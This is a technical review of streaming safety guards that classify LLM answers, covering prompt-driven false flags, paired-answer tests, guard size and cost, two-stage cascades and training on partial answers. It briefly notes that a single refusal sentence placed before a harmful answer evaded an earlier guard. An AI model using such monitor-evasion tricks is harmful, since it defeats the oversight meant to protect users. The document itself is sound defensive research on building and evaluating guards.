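Judging an answer by its prompt fails when the generator refuses most harmful requests. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave 6,000 prompts to seven open generators and had a language model judge whether each answer complied with a malicious intent. The original data sets labelled 53% of the prompts malicious, yet at least 93% of the answers to those prompts were safe. A guard that judges only the prompt must also give all seven generators' answers the same verdict, but the generators failed on different prompts. Of the 509 prompts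 that drew a harmful answer from at least one generator, only 18 drew one from all seven.

The 93% needs careful interpretation because about five in six of the prompts labeled malicious are prompt injections, which are attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. Only 520 prompts came from AdvBench, a collection of plainly harmful requests. But even if every harmful answer in the study had been a response to an AdvBench prompt, about 58% of the answers to AdvBench prompts would still have been safe.

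Mishra and colleagues also ran two open guards on their test answers, first with only the prompt and then with the prompt and the complete answer. The last column follows from their precision and recall and the 3.56% of answers that were harmful:

| Guard | Input | Harmful answers flagged | Flags that were correct | Safe answers flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7B | prompt only | 84% | 6% | about 49% |
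| | prompt and answer | 74% | 50% | about 3% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | prompt only | 73% | 5% | about 49% |
| | prompt and answer | 45% | 17% | about 8% |

Given only the prompt, both guards catch more of the harmful answers but would also block half of the safe ones. WildGuard clearly uses the answer when given all of it, but at the first few tokens of a streamed answer, any guard has little more than the prompt.

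### Two answers to one question

*HaloGuard 2.0* reports a direct test for the shortcut. The guard has 0.8 billion parameters and scores every token of an answer. Its makers first trained a base version on data that included 144,721 unsafe answers, only 2.2% of which had any safe text before the harm. This is expected, because generators that comply with a harmful request tend to start at once. With so few safe openings in the unsafe answers, the base guard could learn to flag such answers from the first token, before the text contained any evidence of harm.

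For the test, the researchers wrote no new questions into the training data and instead set aside 332 separate prompts, each with two generated answers. One answer begins safely and turns unsafe partway through, while its twin stays safe to the end. Since the prompt is the same, only the answer can tell the guard which one to stop. The pair counts here follow from the reported percentages:

| What the base guard flagged | Pairs | Share |
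|---|---|---|
| Only the unsafe answer (correct) | 46 | 13.9% |
| Both answers | 152 | 45.8% |
| Neither answer | 134 | 40.4% |
| Only the safe answer | 0 | 0% |

In 86% of pairs, the guard gave both answers the same verdict. It raised 350 flags, and 57% of them were correct. If it had flagged every answer, 50% of the flags would have been correct.

A test with only the unsafe answers would have made this guard look much better. It flagged 60% of them, with a median first flag 40 tokens before the unsafe text began. But for about three in four of the unsafe answers it flagged, it also flagged the safe answer to the same question. Reacting to the question also increases exposure to unsafe text. In 134 pairs, the guard flagged neither answer, perhaps because the question did not look dangerous enough, so the unsafe answer would have reached the user in full.

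The best evidence that the guard's verdicts depend mainly on the prompt is the large share of pairs with identical verdicts. The researchers also argue that a guard using the answers would sometimes get a pair backwards, and that this one never did. That is weak evidence, because a perfect guard would never get a pair backwards either. If the 46 differing verdicts had been random, about half should have gone the wrong way, so the answers evidently had some effect.

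The timing of false positives also suggests that the guard reacts to the question. In an intermediate version of the guard, 37.4% of the false positives on standard test sets came within the first three tokens of the answer. At the first token, this version gave an average score of 0.59 to safe answers that it would wrongly flag and 0.24 to those it would pass. The first token carries almost no information about harm, so nearly all of that difference must come from the prompt. Ignoring verdicts until the answer reaches a minimum length would probably delay many of these false blocks without preventing them, because the guard would still receive the same question when its verdicts began to count.

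### One answer after two questions

The reverse test keeps the answer fixed and changes the question. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, took 250 safe answers, attached each one to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe prompt, and asked eight guards to classify the answer. The table gives the increase in the share of answers flagged when the prompt changed from safe to unsafe:

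| Guard | Increase in answers flagged |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 42.4 percentage points |
| WildGuard | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.8 |
| Granite Guardian | 14.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 13.2 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 6.0 |
| NemoGuard (NVIDIA) | 0.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.0 |

LLaDA-Guard, the researchers' own guard, compares how well the answer's words fit the labels "safe" and "unsafe". NemoGuard and ShieldGemma use separate templates for judging prompts and answers, and Lek and colleagues credit these templates for the two guards' near-zero results.

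ShieldGemma's zero is limited evidence that the question doesn't influence it, because a guard that flags very little has few verdicts to change. On complete answers from BeaverTails, Lek and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.25 for the 2B ShieldGemma, 0.69 for the 9B and 0.29 for the 27B. NemoGuard reached 0.77 on the same answers, so it is the more convincing example of a guard that detects harm without being influenced by the question.

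The increases for WildGuard and Qwen3Guard are much larger than their error rates on answers that generators wrote for the test questions. WildGuard flagged about 3% of safe answers in the study by Mishra and colleagues, and the ordinary Qwen3Guard flagged at most 7.5% of the complete safe answers in StreamSafe. Refusals may explain part of the gap. A generator's safe answer to a harmful request often contains a refusal, which a guard can recognise easily. An ordinary helpful answer placed after a harmful request lacks this signal and may look like compliance. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) treats refusal wording as a separate shortcut and tests it by varying the refusal phrase while keeping the harmful content the same. A single refusal sentence in front of a harmful answer was enough to evade an earlier HaloGuard model.

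Some changes in verdict could also be correct. "Yes, that amount is enough" is harmless after a question about salt in soup and harmful after a question about poisoning someone. The results from Lek and colleagues therefore measure the influence of the prompt, and only part of that influence may be error. The results come from complete answers. On a short prefix, the guard has less of the answer to judge, so the question probably influences its verdict more.

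### First flags compared with human-marked onsets

*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the timing of three guards' first flags with human judgment. The researchers sampled 300 answers in which the unsafe part was easy to locate, and annotators marked the tokens that contained explicit risk. The first marked token was the onset of the risk. For each guard, the researchers recorded the position of the first flag as a share of the answer's length.

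The 8B streaming variant of Qwen3Guard and the 7B monitor that Li and colleagues trained on FineHarm flagged answers systematically earlier than the human-marked onsets of unsafe text, with many more flags near the beginning of the answer. The flags from NExT-Guard, which tracks selected internal signals of an existing guard, followed the marked onsets closely. Fang and colleagues show these results as distributions and give no average distance in tokens between flag and onset. Two distributions can match even when the flags on individual answers come too early or too late.

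They blame the early flags on isolated keywords, not on the question. In some of their examples, the streaming Qwen guard flagged too early even when it received only the answer. But all 300 answers are unsafe, so the timing of the flags alone cannot establish the cause. The answers were also chosen because their harm is easy to locate, which leaves out cases where people might disagree about where the harm begins.

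### When an early flag is justified

A flag raised before the unsafe text begins can be a correct forecast. The guard from Kavumba and colleagues bases its forecast on both the prompt and the text so far. The question is legitimate evidence for a forecast because the same opening sentence can lead to different answers depending on the question.

A forecast at the first token should roughly equal the rate at which the generator answers such questions harmfully. For the generators that Mishra and colleagues tested, that rate was at most 7% over all prompts with a malicious label, far below a threshold of 0.5. The training data in *HaloGuard 2.0*, by contrast, contained 264,059 answers to harmful prompts, and up to 55% of them were unsafe, partly because the researchers used generators with reduced safety training. A first-token score of 0.55 would have been a good forecast for those generators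 but is far too high for one that nearly always refuses. The prompt shortcut can therefore be a forecast that was accurate in training but is wrong for the product the guard protects.

Paired answers help to tell a useful forecast from the shortcut. Suppose a user asks how burglars open cheap padlocks. One answer turns into usable instructions at token 61, and the other goes on to recommend a better lock. With a threshold of 0.5, two guards might give these invented scores:

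| Guard | Answer | Token 1 | Token 20 | Token 50 | Token 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | turns unsafe | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| | stays safe | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Forecast | turns unsafe | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| | stays safe | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Both guards stop the unsafe answer before its unsafe content begins, and the shortcut guard does so earlier. Telling the guards apart requires comparing their scores on the unsafe answer with those on its safe twin. As the two texts diverge, the forecasting guard's scores separate, while the shortcut guard's scores barely change.

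Lek and colleagues' test on complete answers complements this one. If a guard flags a complete, self-contained safe answer because of the question, the flag cannot be justified as a prediction of what comes next, because no text remains to predict.

Kavumba and colleagues report some evidence that forecasting need not increase false blocks. The 8B streaming Qwen guard flagged 89.9% of unsafe answers on time and 4.6% of safe answers on XSTest, and their own 8B guard did a little better on both measures. However, a guard could pass many of the safe XSTest answers by recognising that the question is harmless, so the result does not rule out that the guards are judging the question instead of the answer. Safe answers to harmful questions would be a harder test.

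Training on pairs can also mislead a guard, which may learn to recognise the writing style if the two answers come from different generators. *HaloGuard 2.0* describes an early round of retraining on such pairs. The share of test pairs judged correctly rose from 13.9% to 88%, but F1 on six ordinary test sets improved by only 0.16 points on a scale of 100. The researchers attribute part of the difference between these gains to style, and later took both answers in each pair from the same generator.

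A single pair is also not a fair test of a forecasting guard if both answers share a risky opening, because stopping both may be reasonable. To check the guard's forecasts, an operator can sample many answers to each question from the product's own generator and compare the guard's scores on partial answers with whether the full answers turn out unsafe. If the forecasts are accurate, about 60% of the partial answers that score around 0.6 should turn out unsafe.

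### Hiding the question

The simplest way to remove the question's influence is to give the guard only the answer. This would prevent the guard from flagging a refusal just because the request was harmful, but it would also remove information the guard sometimes needs. *HaloGuard 2.0* gives the example of "Sure, here is the recipe", which may be harmless or harmful depending on what the user asked for.

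The question also helps predict whether the answer is unsafe. Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on prompts with complete answers, then tested them with the answers removed. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds. Random scores would give about 0.04 on their data. Four of the classifiers reached 0.38 to 0.51 from the prompt alone and 0.65 to 0.71 with the complete answer. But at the thresholds chosen for prompts alone, more than half of the answers these four flagged were safe.

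Even when the guard doesn't receive the question, the answer can reveal the subject. In the FineHarm answer about hacking an email account, the generator repeated the request as a heading, so the guard would still receive the alarming words. In the examples from Fang and colleagues, the Qwen guard flagged an answer too early even without the question, which suggests that some false blocks would remain.

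A less drastic option is to keep the question as context and tell the guard what to judge. The template that Yu and colleagues use for training and checking includes the user's question, an instruction to judge only the current response, and a warning that the response may be incomplete. They do not report results without that instruction, so its effect is unknown. Another option is to train the guard on paired answers without changing its input.

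An operator can measure how much a guard depends on the question by running it with an empty answer, or with a neutral first word such as "The", and counting the prompts that already score above the threshold. For those prompts, the answer check is really a prompt check. Running it before the generator starts would save computation and avoid showing the user a fragment of an answer. It would also let the operator see how many safe answers the guard blocks because of the question alone.

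## Lightweight guards compared with larger ones

A lightweight guard can be nearly as accurate as one ten times its size when both check complete answers. Lightweight guards have about 2 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones have about 7 billion or more. Most comparisons of guards by size use complete texts and each guard's standard threshold. They therefore give only indirect evidence about streaming, where an operator needs to know how much unsafe text a guard withholds and how many safe answers it blocks.

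### Sizes within one family

Size is easiest to isolate within a family, because the makers usually train all the models on much the same data. *HaloGuard 2.0* lists F1 scores that the Qwen team reported for answers, on a scale of 100. The English figures are averages over six test sets, and the last column comes from one test set in 17 languages:

| Guard | Size | English | 17 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
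| Qwen3Guard, ordinary | 0.6B | 81.3 | 74.2 |
| | 4B | 83.6 | 78.1 |
| | 8B | 83.6 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming | 0.6B | 78.8 | 70.6 |
| | 4B | 81.0 | 75.5 |
| | 8B | 80.4 | 75.8 |
| ShieldGemma | 9B | 62.3 | 46.8 |
| | 27B | 65.6 | 50.4 |

Increasing model size from 0.6B to 4B parameters adds about two points in English and four to five across the 17 languages, but increasing it from 4B to 8B adds almost nothing. The streaming variants score 2.5 to 3.1 points below ordinary variants of the same size, so in English the choice of variant matters about as much as the choice between 0.6B and 4B.

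F1 does not show how many safe answers each size flags. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) measured this on 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless complete answers. In strict mode, the 8B Qwen3Guard caught 95.8% of the harmful answers and flagged none of the harmless ones. The 0.6B version caught 92.8% and flagged two of the 300 harmless ones (0.7%). A difference of two answers could easily be chance, and the harmless answers were easy to classify because they responded to everyday requests with nothing alarming in them.

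Whether the "controversial" label counted as safe or unsafe affected detection more than the guard's size did. When it counted as safe, detection fell to 88.8% for the 8B guard and 87.2% for the 0.6B one, a gap of 1.6 points.

ShieldGemma's scores seem to depend far more on the set-up than on the model's size. On the BeaverTails test set, the Qwen team reported an F1 of 67.6 for the 27B model, about five points above the 9B model. Lek and colleagues measured 29 for the 27B model and 69 for the 9B on BeaverTails answers. The two scores for the 27B model differ by almost 40 points, presumably because the teams used different policies, templates or thresholds.

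The larger Llama Guard did not score higher either. The 8B Llama Guard 3 averages 70.5 on the six English test sets, and the 12B Llama Guard 4 averages 68.9. The two differ in more than size, because Llama Guard 4 is a newer generation and also classifies images.

The closest evidence on partial answers comes from the three Qwen2.5 classifiers that Li and colleagues trained on FineHarm. When the classifiers checked at every token, each larger model wrongly blocked more safe answers, and the 7B model caught no more harmful answers than the 1.5B model. These classifiers are not released guards, and the test did not measure exposure to unsafe text. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a larger guard handles partial answers better.

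### Guards from different families

The English guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* has 0.8 billion parameters and averages 83.63 on the six English test sets, compared with 83.57 for both the 4B and 8B ordinary Qwen3Guard models. It is scored under a harder rule, because a flag at any token counts as its verdict, while the ordinary Qwen3Guard models classify the finished answer once.

However, the guard's makers adapted it to these test sets. They chose its two thresholds on the same answers they used to score it. When they chose the thresholds on half of the answers and scored the guard on the other half, its average fell to 83.3. They also looked for the guard's errors on the six test sets and generated new training answers to correct them. They screened out copies and near-copies of the test answers, but the guard was still trained on the kinds of cases these tests contain.

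The averages also hide large differences:

| Test set | HaloGuard 2.0, 0.8B | Qwen3Guard, ordinary, 8B | Safe answers flagged by HaloGuard 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 96.4 | 87.2 | 0.0% |
| SafeRLHF | 81.7 | 70.5 | 17.7% |
| BeaverTails | 83.0 | 86.6 | 18.3% |
| XSTest | 85.4 | 92.1 | 5.4% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 83.5 | 86.1 | 27.0% |
| WildGuardTest | 71.9 | 78.9 | 4.9% |

The smaller guard leads by a wide margin on two test sets and trails on the other four. It flags 14.3% of the safe answers in all six sets combined. On BeaverTails, it caught 81% of unsafe answers. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the 8B streaming Qwen guard had already caught 89% within six sentences, and it flagged fewer safe answers (10.8%). The comparison is rough because the two studies may have drawn different samples from BeaverTails, but it does not suggest that the 0.8B guard would withhold more unsafe text at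 the same rate of false blocks.

In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 open guards, from 110 million to 20 billion parameters, on 79,331 texts and found that size was a poor guide to recall. The correlation between recall and size (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.21, which could easily arise by chance (p = 0.48). The 4B Qwen3Guard had the highest recall, at 84%, while the largest model, OpenAI's 20B gpt-oss-safeguard, came second to last with 25%.

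Larger guards may still have a moderate advantage, because differences in training could hide it in a sample of only 14 guards from many makers. Harsh and colleagues also tested the guards only on prompts, not answers. All the safe texts came from one collection, where the label depends on an automatic toxicity score, so some of them are probably borderline.

More seriously, Harsh and colleagues ranked the guards by recall alone. The published precision and recall imply that the 4B Qwen3Guard flagged about 46% of the safe texts, and gpt-oss-safeguard only about 7%. Qwen3Guard ranked first with 84% recall, but when they counted its "controversial" label as safe, its recall fell to 47%, which would have put it tenth. Its rank therefore depends on how readily it flags text.

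### Comparing guards at the same false-block rate

Any guard can catch more unsafe answers by flagging more answers overall, including safe ones. Comparing guards at standard thresholds therefore doesn't separate how often a guard flags text from how well it tells safe text from unsafe text.

In a hypothetical example, a small guard and a larger one each check 100 unsafe answers and 1,000 safe ones every 50 tokens, while users see the text as it is generated. Each unsafe answer has 400 tokens and becomes unsafe at token 101, so without a guard users would see 300 unsafe tokens per answer, or 30,000 in total. With a guard, they see 50 unsafe tokens from an answer flagged at token 150, 150 from one flagged at token 250, and all 300 from one the guard misses.

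| Guard | Threshold | Flagged at token 150 | Flagged at token 250 | Missed | Exposure reduction | Safe answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.5 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 72% | 120 |
| Larger | 0.5 | 70 | 15 | 15 | 66% | 30 |
| Small | 0.8 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 52% | 30 |
| Larger | 0.3 | 88 | 7 | 5 | 77% | 120 |

At the standard threshold of 0.5, the small guard seems to protect users better, but it blocks four times as many safe answers. When both guards block 30 safe answers, the larger one protects better by 14 points, and when both block 120, by only five. With other guards, the order could reverse from one rate of blocked safe answers to another, so the comparison should use a rate that is acceptable for the product.

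To set up the comparison, an operator runs each guard at its planned step on the same safe answers, then uses the answers' peak scores to choose that guard's threshold. A guard that returns only a label gives the operator few settings to match, but most open guards also provide the probability behind the label.

The results from Harsh and colleagues contain a few pairs that happen to have similar false positive rates:

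| Guard | Size | Unsafe texts flagged | Safe texts flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 8B | 69% | 25% |
| DuoGuard | 0.5B | 64% | 24% |
| ShieldGemma | 2B | 45% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 33% | 11% |
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" counted as safe | 4B | 47% | 7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20B | 25% | 7% |

In the first pair, the larger guard catches five percentage points more. In the other two, the smaller guard catches 12 and 22 points more. These rates are uncertain because a chart in the same paper implies higher ones for most of the guards. It gives about 36% and 37% for the first pair and 26% and 27% for the second, so the guards within each of those pairs remain comparable. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the chart implies 21%, which would be a worse result.

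Karne also found only a loose connection between a guard's size and its detection of harmful requests when every guard was set to flag 1% of ordinary requests. Among the harmful requests that the generator answered, the 7B WildGuard's detection rate was fairly close to that of the 120B gpt-oss-safeguard, while the 8B Llama Guard 3 caught hardly any.

A small guard with well-spread scores can do better than a larger one when the limit on false positives is very strict. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) compares a classifier of 395 million parameters with a guard of 1.24 billion that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The two were about equally accurate overall, but the classifier kept far more of its recall at a strict false positive rate. The reasoning changed the larger guard's initial verdict on only about 5% of inputs and took about 100 times as much computing.

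### What a 38-million-parameter classifier can detect

A test on biology answers indicates that Granite Guardian HAP, IBM's 38-million-parameter classifier for hate, abuse and profanity, is little help with other kinds of harm.

In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) tested the classifier on answers to 47 sets of matched biology questions. Each set had a harmless question and a "dual-use" one, whose answer could help both legitimate research and misuse. At the study's chosen thresholds, the classifier flagged none of these answers from either generator, Gemini 3.5 Flash or o4-mini. On a separate set of legitimate biology questions, it flagged 4.4% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers and 7.7% of o4-mini's, so it blocked some useful answers.

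The cause is not certain. The classifier accepts at most 512 tokens, and 1,042 of the 1,736 texts in the study reached that limit, including at least one answer in every matched pair. The software cut off the remainder of those texts, and the classifier may have missed something in the omitted parts. But a dangerous laboratory procedure can be polite, so a model trained to detect abusive language would probably miss it even with the full answer.

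The results by category from Harsh and colleagues fit this explanation. EthicalEye, a toxicity classifier with 270 million parameters, flagged 90% of harassment and 92% of profanity, the highest rates of all 14 guards, but only 19% of violent content. The 8B Granite Guardian flagged 54% of harassment, 83% of profanity and 90% of violent content. Part of EthicalEye's lead comes from flagging more text in general, since it also flagged about 36% of safe texts. A very small classifier could still usefully catch insults at every step, alongside a guard that covers dangerous instructions.

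### Time and memory per check

In the usual 16-bit format, each parameter takes up two bytes of memory. The times below come from Waibl and colleagues, who ran these guards on an H100, a data-centre chip, one complete answer at a time:

| Guard | Memory for the weights (calculated) | Time per check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | about 1 GB | 50 ms |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | about 4 GB | 40 ms |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | about 16 GB | 130 ms |
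| WildGuard, 7B | about 14 GB | 180 ms |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8B | about 16 GB | 210 ms |

ShieldGemma was the fastest guard in the table, but its speed is of little use because it caught only 18% of the harmful answers. The 0.6B Qwen3Guard caught 92.8%.

The 8B Qwen3Guard is 13 times as large as the 0.6B version but took only 2.6 times as long. Both took 190 ms on prompts alone. Starting each run takes some time whatever the model's size, and for a single short text this can be longer than the computation.

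The saving is larger when one chip serves many users. When Waibl and colleagues processed many answers together, the 0.6B guard cost about a seventh as much as the 8B one. Processing answers together also helped the 0.8B HaloGuard 2.0 guard, which took 22.2 ms to process one new token for a single answer and 23.7 ms to process one for each of 64 answers, or 0.37 ms per token. But each user's answer still advances one token every 23.7 ms, or about 42 tokens a second, so a faster generator would have to wait or show unchecked text. HaloGuard's makers expect that a standard optimisation, which they did not apply, would considerably shorten the time for a single answer.

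Guards that screen only prompts can be smaller still. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, cites Meta's figures for its Prompt Guard 2. On the A100, an older chip, the 22-million-parameter version checks 512 tokens in 19.3 ms, and the 86-million-parameter version takes 92.4 ms.

An operator can use the savings from a small guard to check more often. Suppose one check by a larger guard costs as much as seven by a small one. The answers are the same as before, with 400 tokens and an onset at token 101. The small guard catches 80% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 2% of safe prefixes. The larger one catches 95% and wrongly flags 0.5%. Each guard flags an unsafe answer either at its first check after the onset or never:

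| Guard | Check every | Cost per answer, in small checks | Exposure reduction | Safe answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 tokens | 8 | 67% | 2–15% |
| Larger | 400 tokens | 7 | 0% | 0.5% |
| Larger | 200 tokens | 14 | 63% | 0.5–1% |
| Larger | 50 tokens | 56 | 79% | 0.5–4% |

The low end of each range for blocked answers assumes that errors are fully correlated across checks, and the high end assumes that they are independent. For about the same money, the small guard prevents two-thirds of the exposure, while the larger guard can check only once, after the user has read the whole answer. With twice the budget, the larger guard can check each answer twice, which prevents almost as much exposure as the small guard does and blocks far fewer safe answers.

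With a hold-back buffer, the larger guard would prevent 95% of the exposure at any of these step lengths, and the small one 80%. Longer steps would increase waiting time instead of exposure.

### A small guard first, a larger one second

In a two-stage arrangement, a small guard checks every step and a larger one rechecks any prefix the small one flags. The generator stops only if both flag the prefix.

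The small guard can have a low threshold, because its flags no longer stop an answer by themselves. Its misses matter more, since the larger guard never checks an unsafe answer that the small one passes.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes such a system for Anthropic's Claude, built from closed models. The first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes on 10% of traffic. The system therefore uses about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second classifier on all traffic. The first stage accounts for 77% of the system's compute, so making it lighter would save more than reducing the share it passes on.

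The first stage can also be a monitor inside the generator. *PGuard* reports that its monitor added 0.82% to 2.26% to the total running time of a 122-billion-parameter generator. In its two-stage version, the monitor scores every token and sends only flagged text to an external guard that reasons about the case. A reasoning guard is a poor choice for checking every step. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) explains that such a guard must write a new chain of reasoning for each check, and that a 200-token chain takes about 201 runs of the model instead of one. A reasoning guard runs far less often as a second stage, but reasoning had little effect on the 1.24B guard's verdicts, which suggests that the operator should test whether it is worth the delay.

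An invented example shows how the costs and errors combine. A product generates 10,000 answers of 400 tokens, of which 100 are unsafe from token 101 on, and the first guard checks each one every 50 tokens. The guards have these error rates per answer:

- The small guard flags 10% of safe answers and misses 5% of unsafe ones.
- The larger guard flags 2% of safe answers and misses 5% of unsafe ones.

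Both flag the unsafe answers they catch at token 150. Each flagged answer goes to the larger guard once, and one of its checks again costs as much as seven small ones. The table ignores the checks saved by stopping answers early:

| | Small guard alone | Larger guard alone | Two stages, unrelated mistakes | Two stages, same mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers blocked | 990 | 198 | about 20 | 198 |
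| Unsafe answers stopped | 95 | 95 | about 90 | 95 |
| Exposure reduction | 79% | 79% | 75% | 79% |
| Small checks | 80,000 | 0 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Larger checks | 0 | 80,000 | 1,085 | 1,085 |
| Total cost, in small checks | 80,000 | 560,000 | about 88,000 | about 88,000 |

If the two guards' mistakes are unrelated, the larger guard wrongly confirms 2% of the small guard's 990 false flags, so about 20 safe answers are blocked. It also clears about five unsafe answers that the small guard caught. Of the answers stopped, 18% are then safe, compared with 91% for the small guard alone and 68% for the larger one alone. Using both guards in this way takes about a sixth as much computation as running the larger guard at every step.

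If the second check takes 130 ms and the display runs at 40 tokens a second, the user sees about five more tokens before each stop, which lowers the exposure reduction from 75% to 74%. The delay could be longer for a long answer because the larger guard has to process the prompt and the whole prefix from the start.

The count of 1,085 checks by the larger guard also holds only if the small guard does not flag a cleared answer again. If it flagged all 1,085 answers at all eight steps, the larger guard would run about 8,700 times, and total compute would rise to about a quarter of that needed to run the larger guard alone. The software could ignore further flags on a cleared answer, but the answer might become unsafe later. It would be safer to ignore them only for a limited stretch, such as the next 100 tokens, or until the score rises well above its level when the answer was cleared.

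The small guard can also decide the clear cases itself and send the larger guard only those with scores close to its threshold. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) analyses this approach. With a threshold of 0.5 and a margin of 0.1, the larger guard would check answers scoring between 0.4 and 0.6, including some just below the threshold that the small guard would otherwise have allowed. A score of 0.9 would stop the answer at once, without a check by the larger guard. The margin has to suit the threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, a margin of 0.05 sends on answers scoring from 0.10 to 0.20, while a margin of 0.15 sends on everything from 0 to 0.30, which may include most ordinary answers.

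### When both guards make the same mistakes

If the larger guard wrongly flags only answers that the small guard also wrongly flags, the second check removes far fewer false blocks. In the example, 198 safe answers remain blocked instead of 20. The operator still gets the larger guard's accuracy, but no better, at about a sixth of the price.

Shared misses let the arrangement stop slightly more unsafe answers than unrelated misses would. If both guards miss the same five of 100 unsafe answers, the larger guard confirms all 95 that the small guard flags. But the arrangement can never stop more unsafe answers than the small guard flags. If a new kind of attack lowers the small guard's detection to 50%, the arrangement stops at most half of the unsafe answers that attack produces, however accurate the larger guard is. Sending the larger guard a random sample of unflagged answers would reveal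 such a gap, although too late for the users who received them.

Two sizes of guard from the same family are likely to share many mistakes, because they learned from similar examples and labels. Guards from different makers can also share a weakness. In the test by Lek and colleagues, the question influenced the verdicts of Qwen3Guard and WildGuard most. If one of them wrongly flags a refusal because of the question, the other may well flag it too. NVIDIA's NemoGuard, whose verdicts barely changed in that test, would probably correct more of those errors.

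An operator can measure how much the guards' mistakes overlap by running both on the same 1,000 safe answers. Suppose the small guard flags 100 and the larger one flags 20. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will flag about two of the same answers. If the small guard also flags all 20 that the larger one does, the second stage will block as many safe answers as the larger guard would on its own. The operator should use the larger guard's verdict on the prefix where the small guard first flagged the answer, since its verdict on the complete answer may differ.

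## Guards trained to judge partial answers

Training a guard on unfinished answers can greatly reduce the number of safe answers it blocks, usually with little loss of detection. *Guard Vector* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model, both checking answers every 100 characters. The version trained on complete answers blocked 39% of safe answers, while the version trained on unfinished answers blocked 1.1%.

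Each training prefix needs a label, and there are several ways to choose one. Suppose a user asks how phone scams work and the generator writes five sentences. Sentences 1 and 2 introduce the subject, 3 and 4 give a usable script for defrauding someone, and 5 warns that this is illegal. The last column estimates how likely the answer is to turn out harmful (the figures are invented):

| Text so far | Label of the full answer | Onset label | Label of the newest sentence | Forecast |
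|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | unsafe | safe | safe | 0.14 |
| Sentences 1–2 | unsafe | safe | safe | 0.39 |
| Sentences 1–3 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | 0.90 |
| Sentences 1–4 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | 0.90 |
| Sentences 1–5 | unsafe | unsafe | safe | 0.90 |

### Copying the label of the full answer

A guard can be trained on partial answers without new annotation by giving every prefix the label of the answer it came from. But safe and unsafe answers often begin in the same way. Suppose 100 training answers open with "Sure, here are the steps" and 70 of them later become unsafe. The guard receives this opening 100 times, 70 of them with the label "unsafe", and the score that minimises its training error is 0.70. With a threshold of 0.5, it will stop every answer that opens this way, including the safe ones.

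A score of 0.70 is a correct forecast for the training data but far too high for a product where such answers rarely become unsafe. When the guard also receives the user's question, copied labels make it more likely to judge the question instead of the answer.

Li and colleagues found some evidence of this problem. When they trained their monitor only on labels for whole answers, not for individual words, it often raised false alarms.

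### Labelling prefixes as safe until the harm begins

An onset label avoids teaching the guard that a harmless opening is unsafe. Lee and colleagues at the Korean telecommunications company KT describe their labels as inherited from the full answer, but in an unsafe answer they label every prefix that ends before the first harmful content as safe, and only later ones as unsafe. They do not explain how they located that point. They also discarded unsafe answers in which they found no harmful prefix, and answers whose labels went from safe to unsafe and back, so the training data probably contain few unclear cases.

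The dataset was built by cutting 10,099 Korean answers into prefixes at every 100 characters and removing surplus examples until safe and unsafe prefixes were about equally common. This left 29,547 prefixes. The guard receives the answer without the question and predicts one of two special tokens that stand for "safe" and "unsafe".

The model they trained was already a guard. To build it, they subtracted the parameters of an ordinary Llama model from those of Llama Guard 3 and added the difference to a Korean version of Llama. This gave a Korean guard without any further training. The table compares that merged guard with two versions that they trained further. The company test has 3,671 safe and 3,671 unsafe answers, and Kor Ethical QA, a public data set, has 14,573 of each. The last two columns refer to checks every 100 characters:

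| Test set | Further training | Safe answers blocked, one check | Safe answers blocked, repeated checks | Unsafe answers missed | Mean position of first flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company test | none | 0.4% | 2.6% | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| | complete answers | 0.9% | 39.0% | 0.2% | 40.8% |
| | prefixes | 0.8% | 1.1% | 2.1% | 49.3% |
| Kor Ethical QA | none | 0.4% | 4.7% | 5.8% | 54.3% |
| | complete answers | 2.9% | 79.5% | 0.03% | 48.8% |
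| | prefixes | 0.5% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 56.6% |

Prefix training reduced both kinds of error on both test sets compared with the merged guard. Compared with training on complete answers, it blocked far fewer safe answers but missed about two to three more unsafe answers in every 100 and flagged the others later. The delay is small in absolute terms, since answers in the company test average roughly 200 characters and a delay of 8.5% is about 17 characters.

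These positions are also imprecise because the answers are short. For an answer of 250 characters, the guard runs after 100, 200 and 250 characters, so it cannot flag the answer before 40% of the text. The averages also leave out answers the guard missed.

Repeated checks can block more safe answers because the guard has more chances to make a mistake or because it judges fragments badly. The tests of off-the-shelf guards did not show which cause matters more, but the short answers in the company test help to settle this. A safe answer in that test has at most 2.9 prefixes on average. If the guard trained on complete answers had made mistakes on fragments as rarely as on complete answers (0.9%), it would have blocked at most about 2.7% of safe answers. It blocked 39%, so nearly all the increase came from misjudging fragments.

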